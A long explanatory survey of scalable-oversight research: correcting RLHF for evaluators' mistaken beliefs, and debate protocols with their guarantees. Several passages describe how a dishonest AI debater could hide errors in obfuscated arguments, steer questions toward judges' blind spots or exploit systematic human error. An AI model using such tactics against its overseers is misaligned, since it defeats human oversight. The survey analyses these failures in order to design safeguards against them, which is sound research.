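Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of observations needed. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice and knows that four features matter: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough to work out how much she likes each feature. If the developer also knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, her scores for three stories are enough.

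V has to be a linear subspace, which limits the knowledge it can express. It can express that scariness is worth exactly the opposite of moral lessons, but not that errors are never good. If a subspace contains a vector in which errors are worth −6 points, it also contains the reversed vector, in which they are worth +6.

### Completeness

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero, which means that the scores determine every true return. Their completeness theorem gives a way to check for this. The model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed they saw:

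λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) ε(o), summed over all o

The weights Z can be negative. If V allows every reward vector, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The same weights convert scores into true returns, so that G(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) G_O(o). In the clean-log example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the return is the sum of the scores, 10 + (−6) = 4.

Evaluators can misread any number of observations as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem that the system could cause. But if they never notice a certain kind of security hole, and nothing is known in advance about its value, their scores are consistent with a reward function that favours creating it.

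It also may not be enough for evaluators to notice a problem sometimes. Suppose they notice errors only in runs that also finished late. We could infer from their scores how bad they consider an error and a delay together, but not how bad they consider each one, unless they also scored a late run without errors.

### Models that cover the evaluator's own

Nobody has a list of the features that a real evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a developer could substitute another belief model for the true one. They say that a substitute covers the true model if, for every reward vector the true model allows, the substitute allows one that produces the same true returns and the same scores. They prove that if the substitute covers the true model and is complete, any reward vector it allows that fits the scores will give the correct returns.

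One way to show that a model covers another is to find a linear translation from its features to the other's. Suppose that a developer splits "errors left" into "installation errors" and "configuration errors", which the evaluator doesn't distinguish. The developer's features (a, b, c), where b and c are the two kinds of error, translate into the evaluator's as (a, b + c). The translation has to work both for what happened and for what the evaluator believed. A run with a hidden configuration error has true features (1, 0, 1), which translate correctly to (1, 1). In the developer's features, the evaluator's beliefs after seeing the run's clean log are (1, 0, 0), which translate correctly to (1, 0). The developer doesn't have to know the translation, as long as one exists.

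A more detailed model is more likely to cover the true one, but it can leave more ambiguity, and never less. If the only visible error in the logs was an installation error, the developer can't infer from the three-feature model how bad configuration errors are. The developer would need to show the evaluator a configuration error too, or specify in V that both kinds of error are equally bad. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a hand has to press a button on a small grid. A model that lets the reward depend on the grid's orientation leaves some returns ambiguous, and the ambiguity disappears if V excludes such rewards.

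### Borrowing features from a foundation model

To get a model detailed enough to cover a real evaluator's, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. When such a model reads a text, it represents the content internally as a long list of numbers. These numbers would serve as the features. The developer would then proceed as follows:

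1. An adapted copy of the foundation model, standing in for ε, reads what the evaluator saw. Its internal numbers should reflect what the evaluator believed.
2. The developer fits a linear probe, a single list of weights, that predicts the evaluator's scores from those numbers.
3. The original foundation model, standing in for λ, reads the full trajectory. The developer applies the same probe to its internal numbers and uses the result as the reward for training.

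In the clean-log example, the probe would learn from the adapted copy that finished tasks are good and visible errors are bad. The original model would then read the full record and represent the hidden error, so the probe would give a lower score.

The proposal depends on a linear translation from the foundation model's numbers to the evaluator's concepts. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, provides some evidence for this. Researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly in language models, and they use tools called sparse autoencoders to convert a model's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. But the theory requires an exact translation of everything the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator cares whether a proof of a famous conjecture is correct, the foundation model's numbers would have to encode whether it is.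 Lang and Forré accept this and assume a very capable model.

It is less clear how to make the adapted copy share the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and suggest three ways to do it.

The simplest approach applies when the evaluator lacks information but not understanding. The developer can then use the foundation model unchanged and show it only what the evaluator saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is no longer given parts of the record that were hidden from the people it learns from.

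If the evaluator also lacks understanding, the developer could instruct or train the model to think like a typical human evaluator. Language models can imitate people's answers, but it is unclear whether their internal representations change to match. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal representations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. If the adapted copy works like that, it will still represent errors that the evaluator missed, and the probe will learn to link those errors with high scores. But they also cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose internal representations helped predict brain activity in people doing the same task.

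The remaining suggestion is to use a less capable copy saved earlier in the foundation model's training. Such a copy would miss some things, but not necessarily the things that people miss. The same translation would also have to work for both copies, although their internal numbers may have changed during training.

### From the theorems to a working method

The results on ambiguity, completeness and covering are proved, so they hold if their assumptions do. One assumption is that the evaluator's values are a weighted sum of features. This excludes an evaluator who would accept a small error in a draft but not in a finished product, unless the model has a separate feature for each combination. Another assumption is that the learned reward can take the whole trajectory as input, which may be unrealistic in complex environments. Lang and Forré also don't extend the covering theorem to models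 that cover the true one only approximately, or estimate how much feedback their method would need.

The use of exact scores matters because RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which reveal how far apart two scores are but not where zero is. In the clean-log example, scores of 10 and −6 would produce the same choices as scores of 20 and 4. But a developer using 20 and 4 would conclude that an error is worth +4 and that the run with the hidden error is worth 24, more than a run with no errors.

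In ordinary RLHF, an unknown constant is harmless because it raises every return equally. Here the constant is added once for each feature, so the run with two features gets it twice. The problem disappears if feature strengths always add up to the same total, but a foundation model's internal numbers generally don't. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters in practice to experiments.

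Lang and Forré's paper contains no experiments. Lang and colleagues' earlier work tested belief modelling on simulated installation tasks, but the researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs themselves, and the tasks had only a few possible histories. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, and varying how much those evaluators can see. To test the adapted copy directly, they propose training a sparse autoencoder on the original foundation model and applying it to the copy's internal activations. If the copy shares the evaluator's beliefs, the feature for errors should be inactive whenever the evaluator overlooked an error.

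## Debate as a game that honest answers should win

To correct for evaluators' beliefs, a developer needs to know those beliefs in detail, and nobody yet knows how to find them out for real people. Debate requires much less knowledge of the evaluator. Two AI systems argue about a hard question until they narrow it to an easy one, which a person then judges. The aim is to choose rules under which the system with the right answer can always win. Since 2018, theorists have proved that such rules exist, under assumptions that have slowly become more realistic.

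### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The developer trains both by having them debate each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

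In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, and a debater who abandons that line loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go, where an amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

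The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true. They proved results only for the case where both debaters play perfectly and the judge is a fast computer program that makes no mistakes.

### What perfect debaters can settle

Let H be the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. Without any debate, the judge can settle only questions that it can answer alone. If Alice may offer a supporting statement x, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins only if some x survives every possible reply:

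∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another layer. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow as a polynomial of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this until one number is left.

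| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge has to check the additions and decide whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. If she had said six, all her counts could have been true, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Each round halves the range, so 30 rounds reduce a dispute about a billion numbers to a dispute about one.

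The judge didn't need to know anything about the other 15 numbers, but in every round Bob had to know which half contained a false count. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines and works out debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect in the question and the debate to reach the right verdict.

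Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify that step, then three more bits for Alice's result and the two earlier values it depends on. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows at most logarithmically with the question's length. The number can't be much smaller, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers that minimum by at most 3 bits.

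They sum this up as around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem. But 20 is closer to a minimum than a typical figure. If checking the debate takes as many steps as the square of the input's length, their formula gives about 43. They also still assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads and checks every bit correctly. Reading 43 bits is much easier than deciding 43 times whether a medical study is sound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such questions of human judgement for future work.

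### A judge whose answers vary

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had already modelled human judgement mathematically in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, as a "human oracle" that answers yes or no to each question. The answers can be random, so if 70% of people would say yes to a question, each query returns yes with probability 0.7. A debater's query represents the AI system predicting what people would say, while the judge's query represents asking actual people, so only the judge's queries take human time.

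The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater can still have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to collect studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so following the plan could take a great many human decisions. Under the protocol, the debaters do this instead:

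1. Alice carries out the plan one step at a time. When a step needs human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, they continue as if a person had said yes, and otherwise as if a person had said no. One honest random number is enough to make the result random, so neither debater can rig it.
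3. Bob can accept Alice's probability or challenge it. If he accepts, they go on to the next step.
4. If he challenges it, the debate stops. The judge puts that one question to people many times and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and Bob wins if they aren't.
5. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step is the verdict.

For example, Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob challenges this and about 75% of the people asked find one, Alice wins.

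The theorem applies to plans that would give the right verdict more than two thirds of the time if people made every decision themselves. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates, whatever Bob does. If it is no, Alice wins at most 40% against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the proof in Lean.

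### Why small errors must not add up

The judge tests only one of Alice's probabilities, and only roughly, so she might cheat by a tiny amount at every step. Suppose a plan has 1,000 checks and ends in yes only if all of them pass. If each check passes with a probability of 99.9%, the plan ends in yes 37% of the time. If Alice states 99.8% each time, that falls to 14%. Detecting an error of 0.1 percentage points would take an impractical number of human answers, yet together the errors shift the probability of a yes by 23 points.

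The theorem therefore requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if each answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than Kδ. In the plan with 1,000 checks, K is at least 230. A plan that takes the majority of 1,000 answers, each with a 70% chance of being yes, is much more robust. Alice would have to move the probabilities by about 20 percentage points to make the two verdicts equally likely, and a K of 5 is enough.

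The number of human answers needed in step 4 grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the plan. This matters because a plan could become a thousand times longer without needing any more human answers, as long as K stayed the same. However, the protocol is impractical with the constants in the proof. With K at 1, Alice's probability must be within about 0.17 percentage points of the observed share, and the judge needs about 20 million human answers to test this.

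### What asking again can fix

The repeated queries in step 4 remove random error, as pooled votes do, but not systematic error. The protocol tests only whether Alice predicted people's answers correctly, not whether they are right. Suppose a study is sound, but 70% of people would say it has a clear flaw, perhaps because its design is unfamiliar. Alice has to state 70% to survive a challenge. If she states 5% because she knows the study is sound, Bob can challenge her and win.

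Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. Later researchers have studied this problem of systematic oracle error.

### Obfuscated arguments

Another drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible, because the human-checkable version can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The obvious alternative is the method of the prime-counting game, in which the debaters break a claim into parts and expand only the part in dispute.

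That method has a serious weakness. Barnes and Christiano tested the original proposal in debates between people and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

A standard example uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time, which is what keeps RSA encryption secure. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again, and so on. If only one path leads to an error, Bob has a one in ten billion chance of having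 followed it after ten rounds.

The judge can't believe Bob just because he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Estimating where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects and extends it, and no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

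1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice bets on whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities determines an answer to each subclaim, and these answers imply an answer to the original claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she bet on, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
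4. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person's answer settles Alice's bet.

Suppose Alice's claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random for a person to check and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. She gains nothing on average, so Bob has defended his estimates without finding the error.

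Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any strategy Alice uses. He needs somewhat more computing power than she has, but he doesn't have to solve the problems that neither of them can solve. The proof builds his estimates by repeatedly finding a way Alice could exploit them and correcting for it, until no useful way is left. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him. The number of subclaims per round, q, also has to be small, because the bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

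### Stability and the reward ratio

A dishonest Bob could use the same estimates against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Bob can again say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He has denied a true claim outright, but each estimate is only 10 percentage points off, so a human check of any one subclaim earns Alice only 0.1.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. To deny this claim outright, Bob would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some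 study, which gives Alice much more to win.

The rewards also increase by a factor of ρ each round. The reward ratio is r = 1/ρ, and each round's reward is multiplied by r^k, where k counts down to zero. With ρ at 4 and three rounds before the human check, the multipliers are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. An honest Alice may lose some reward in the early rounds if a dishonest Bob makes consistent false estimates. Eventually he must either contradict his earlier estimates or have them checked against the human answer, and by then the reward for catching him outweighs her losses.

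An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the breakdown, or 1/256 in this example. Against a good enough Bob, an Alice who is right about only some questions earns at most 1/256 times the fraction she gets right, plus a small margin. This difference is so small that the developer would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal.

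If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since a dishonest Alice can't win with an unstable argument either. But requiring stability excludes many mathematical proofs, in which one false step ruins the conclusion. They suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

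The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now among the paper's authors.

### Checking sensitivity directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers them all herself. Bob can then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and Alice loses at once if he is right. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it. A person checks the last subclaim.

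Bob can pick subclaims without knowing which are false, but he has to pick them with the right probabilities. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest overall total, which is called the fractional block sensitivity and is equivalent to ρ. Each subclaim's chance of being picked is its weight divided by that total.

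Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support a claim. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong for the majority to change, so Bob gives each of them a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If her conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a paper she has misdescribed. If she says only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error would change the result. The total rises to 50, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

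If Alice gives a wrong answer, Bob stays on a path that leads to an error with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d in a debate of depth d. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and her chance of escaping in all of 300 debates is less than 1%. Checking the whole tree with 99 papers at each level would take about 970,000 human judgements.

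This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the older protocol needs a Bob who adapts to Alice's particular strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The protocol also relies heavily on an accurate judge. An honest Alice should never lose, so a single loss proves that she was wrong. But if people answered 1% of the final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose about 3 of the 300 debates, while a dishonest one might lose only about 8. The developer would have to put each question to several people before treating a loss as proof.

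### A limit on what debate can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d queries to the human oracle, where d is the depth of the argument tree. When ρ is 4 and d is 3, they need at least 52 queries to be right 90% of the time. This holds even if Bob is honest and sees the entire tree.

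The result is consistent with the finding that a judge may need to read only about 20 bits. That figure counts only what the judge reads and assumes Bob already knows where the error is. Li and colleagues also count Bob's search, including each human answer he predicts for himself.

Their limit applies only when the person is a black box, whose answers the debaters can obtain but whose reasoning they can't inspect. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read human judgement like computer code, but they think some more limited way of inspecting it might help. An evaluator model could provide this, although the model would again have to be right.

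### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | Human oracle | Debaters | Question and argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Always right about the final step | Unlimited computing power and perfect play | Any problem in PSPACE, with no randomness in the steps |
| Debate query complexity | Reads and checks each bit correctly | Unlimited computing power | Any problem that efficient debate can settle |
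| Doubly-efficient debate | Can vary at random, but must lead to the right verdict if consulted at every step | The honest debater has limited computing power but predicts human answers accurately | People could check the whole written argument, and K is small |
| Prover-estimator debate | Always right about the final question | An honest Alice can answer every subclaim, and Bob has somewhat more computing power than she does | Alice can find a stable argument; the guarantee is an average over questions |
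| Li and colleagues' protocol | Always right about the final question | An honest Alice can answer every subclaim, and Bob can work out how sensitive the conclusion is | Alice can find an argument with low sensitivity at every step; the guarantee holds for each question |

All five results show that good strategies exist, but none shows that training will find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from AISI, therefore lists guarantees about what the systems explore in training as a separate requirement, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

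Bad human input can do more damage in a debate than a judge's average accuracy suggests, because the debaters choose which question the judge sees. Suppose Alice correctly says there are six primes below 16, and the judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers from 0 to 15 but thinks 2 is not prime because it is even. Bob disputes Alice's count for 0–7, then for 0–3, then for 2–3, and finally for 2 itself. The judge sides with Bob about 2, so the honest answer loses.

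## Debate rules that tolerate systematic human error

The judge who thinks that 2 is not prime can defeat an honest debater because debate protocols have so far relied on people's answers leading to the right verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also relies on this in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper concludes that debate will reward the right behaviour if, among other conditions, developers have "good human input". Where no single mistake does much harm, developers would then keep training the system during use so that its behaviour stays in line with that reward. But if people are systematically wrong, more training will only reinforce the error.

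In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case and the original debate proposal, tries to replace "good human input" with a weaker and more exact condition. He assumes that people are wrong about a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones, and he requires the debate rules to cope with these errors.

### Few errors in unknown places

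Irving models the human oracle as a map:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. For each question, H gives the probability that a person would choose each answer.

He then considers a procedure M that reaches a verdict by asking people a great many questions. M is too expensive to run in full, and debate is a way to get its result while skipping most of the steps. This is only useful if M would give a safe result with real people's answers. M would have to ask often enough to see through random error, and it would have to avoid systematic errors by asking different questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to expect. A developer is more likely to have a procedure that is safe only if people make no mistakes, or only random ones. To make up the difference, the developer needs an assumption about how often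 people are wrong, and a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption is true. Irving's candidate, which he calls G, is:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from μ

μ is a probability distribution over questions. G limits how many mistakes people make but not which questions they get wrong, so it requires far less knowledge than a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

Developers may also know where some of the errors are, and Irving hopes other methods can handle those. In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues suggested that it may be enough to know which questions people can't confidently judge. They also cited psychologists who had partly predicted belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument for a believable conclusion, from people's cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

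### Letting the challenger rewrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question as rejected, R(x) = 1, or accepted, R(x) = 0. Two rules apply:

- When the debate puts a rejected question to people, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.
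- Bob can reject at most a fraction ε of questions, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ.

If G is true, Bob can reject every question that people get wrong and supply the correct answers. He can also use this power to lie. Irving claims that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins in equilibrium (where neither debater could do better by changing strategy) if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions. Irving gives no formal proof, but the reasoning is that if rewriting some permitted set of answers would defeat Alice's argument, Bob, with unlimited computing power, will find that set.

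The prime-counting game shows both the benefit and the drawback of this. Suppose the possible questions are whether each number from 0 to 15 is prime, and all are equally likely under μ. Suppose also that ε is 1/16, so Bob can change one answer. The judge thinks 2 is not prime, so they count five primes below 16 instead of six.

| Alice's claim | Is it true? | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
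| There are exactly five primes | No | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| There are exactly six primes | Yes | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| There are at least four primes | Yes | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Bob refutes the false claim by changing the judge's answer about 2. The rule doesn't help Alice if she honestly says six. Bob could now beat her even in front of a perfect judge by changing the answer about 13. She can still win by claiming "at least four", because the judge counts five and Bob can remove only one. So the developer can trust the result when Alice wins, but her claim may still be true if she loses.

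### A saved copy of the challenger

Bob can't write R down, because it needs an entry for every possible question. Irving's solution is to let a copy of Bob act as the classifier:

1. The developer gives the debaters the question.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob in his current state and calls it Cliff. Anyone can now ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular question. The developer restores Cliff to the saved state each time, so his answers can't depend on what anyone asked him before.
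3. The developer draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for people that Cliff rejects, Bob chooses the answer.

The saved copy prevents Bob from rejecting an answer only after he sees that it hurts him. Step 3 needs no human judgement, so the developer can ask Cliff many questions. If ε is 1%, 10,000 questions should produce about 100 rejections if Cliff is at the limit, or about 200 if he rejects at twice the limit.

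Irving presents this version as incomplete. Before the debate, Cliff has to work out which human answers would be wrong anywhere in it, which could be very hard. It might be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from a claim to its parts. But different parts of an argument can depend on the same human answer, so the developer can't give each part its own share of the rejections, and Irving doesn't know how to solve this.

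Irving is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and the questions people get wrong may not form such a set. Irving hoped to combine his rule with AISI's work on efficient debaters. The protocols from that work, including prover-estimator debate, still assume that people are right about the final question.

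### Ordinary questions and debate questions

G also depends on μ, which Irving says could refer to either a natural or an induced distribution. The natural distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters bring to people at the end of their arguments.

People's error rate on ordinary questions can be very different from their error rate on the questions debaters choose. Suppose there are 1,000,000 ordinary questions, all equally likely, and people are wrong about 10,000 of them, an error rate of 1%. Debaters train to win, and some learn to steer 80% of their queries into those 10,000 questions. People are now wrong about 80% of the questions they receive from these debaters, although the people haven't changed. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate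 safe.

Suppose Bob's allowance ε is 1%. If μ is the induced distribution, he can correct only one in 80 of the wrong answers. Raising ε to 80% would let him correct them all, but it would also let him rewrite most of the human answers in any debate.

If μ is the natural distribution, G is still true and Bob can reject all 10,000 of the questions that people get wrong, wherever Alice steers the debate. But 10,000 questions is a huge allowance for a single debate. Suppose an honest Alice's argument rests on people's answers to 99 questions, each about a different medical study. These are about 0.01% of the million questions, so Bob can reject all 99 and reverse every answer, and Alice loses even if all the studies agree.

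Her chances would be much better if μ covered only those 99 questions. With ε at 5%, Bob could then rewrite only four answers, but he would need to rewrite 17 to overturn a majority of 66 to 33.

The developer can always learn the induced distribution by observing the trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. In either case, someone still has to show that people's error rate on that distribution is below ε. For the induced distribution, they have to show this again whenever further training changes how the debaters argue.

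### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, raised two objections to Irving's post. One is that nobody can check ε by experiment without known correct answers to compare with people's answers, and many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers.

Irving answered that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more resources, such as a larger team, more expertise and more time. If the developer also knows μ, comparing those answers with ordinary judges' answers gives some idea of ε. Suppose ordinary judges and an expert team answer the same 1,000 questions from μ and disagree about 12. If the experts are always right, the judges' error rate is 1.2%. But that figure leaves out any mistakes that both groups make, so it could be much too low.

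His other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this isn't a great option, though he expects developers to need it for many safety settings. They can use it to find how much human error they can guard against while the system still makes progress, which may be less than the amount that exists.

Irving's example of such work was AI safety research, where people's judgement may be especially poor. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They therefore expect research by AI agents to contain undetected systematic errors, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

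Dai's other objection was that few arguments may survive Bob's rewriting. His example was the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. Dai replaced the human oracle with an imaginary one that always answers correctly, and supposed that μ gives equal weight to all programs. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program halts. The oracle answers that bear on this program concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject them all. Alice therefore can't use the oracle, and she wins only if she could have proved the answer without it. The argument about the 99 studies fails for the same reason.

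Irving's reply covered only how to set ε. Dai had asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate, since the objection depends on it. He does in the version with Cliff, because the developer saves the copy after giving the debaters the question. Saving it earlier would make it harder for Bob to target a particular argument. But Cliff would then have to know in advance where people are wrong about every topic that might come up, which would worsen the main difficulty with Cliff.

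Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the error model was too simple. He pointed out that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or stressed, and that manipulation can produce errors in a particular direction. In Irving's model, a person's answer depends only on the question. If what the debaters say beforehand can change the answer, the developer has to treat each combination of a question and everything said before it as a separate question. That makes X far larger and ε harder to measure. Dearnaley would prefer AI systems to study the structure of human error and correct for it, which would reintroduce the evaluator models that debate was meant to avoid.

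### Juries

Another way to reduce judging errors is to replace the single judge with several. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of randomly chosen judges might be better than a single judge. In the 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, AISI cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris develops this into a proposal called debate-by-jury. He starts from a form of judge hacking in which debaters steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. A jury is a partial remedy because an argument that exploits one juror's blind spot may not work on the others.

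Suppose that nine jurors are each wrong about 10% of questions, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then wrong about 0.09% of questions, which in Irving's terms reduces ε by a factor of more than 100. Debaters could still look for the questions the majority gets wrong, but these would be much harder to find. If all nine jurors are wrong about the same questions, however, the majority is also wrong about 10%.

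Voudouris warns that a jury can also increase error when its members share a bias. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, as with a common misconception, the majority is wrong even more often. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes the opposite case, in which independent voters are each right more than half the time and majorities become more accurate as they grow. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews later versions with more realistic premises and considers how they relate to diversity and shared evidence. Shared evidence is a particular concern in a debate because all the jurors hear the same arguments.

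In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. A varied jury could help with individual biases, but it won't do much about limited expertise if none of its members can follow the argument.

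### How many independent judges a panel is worth

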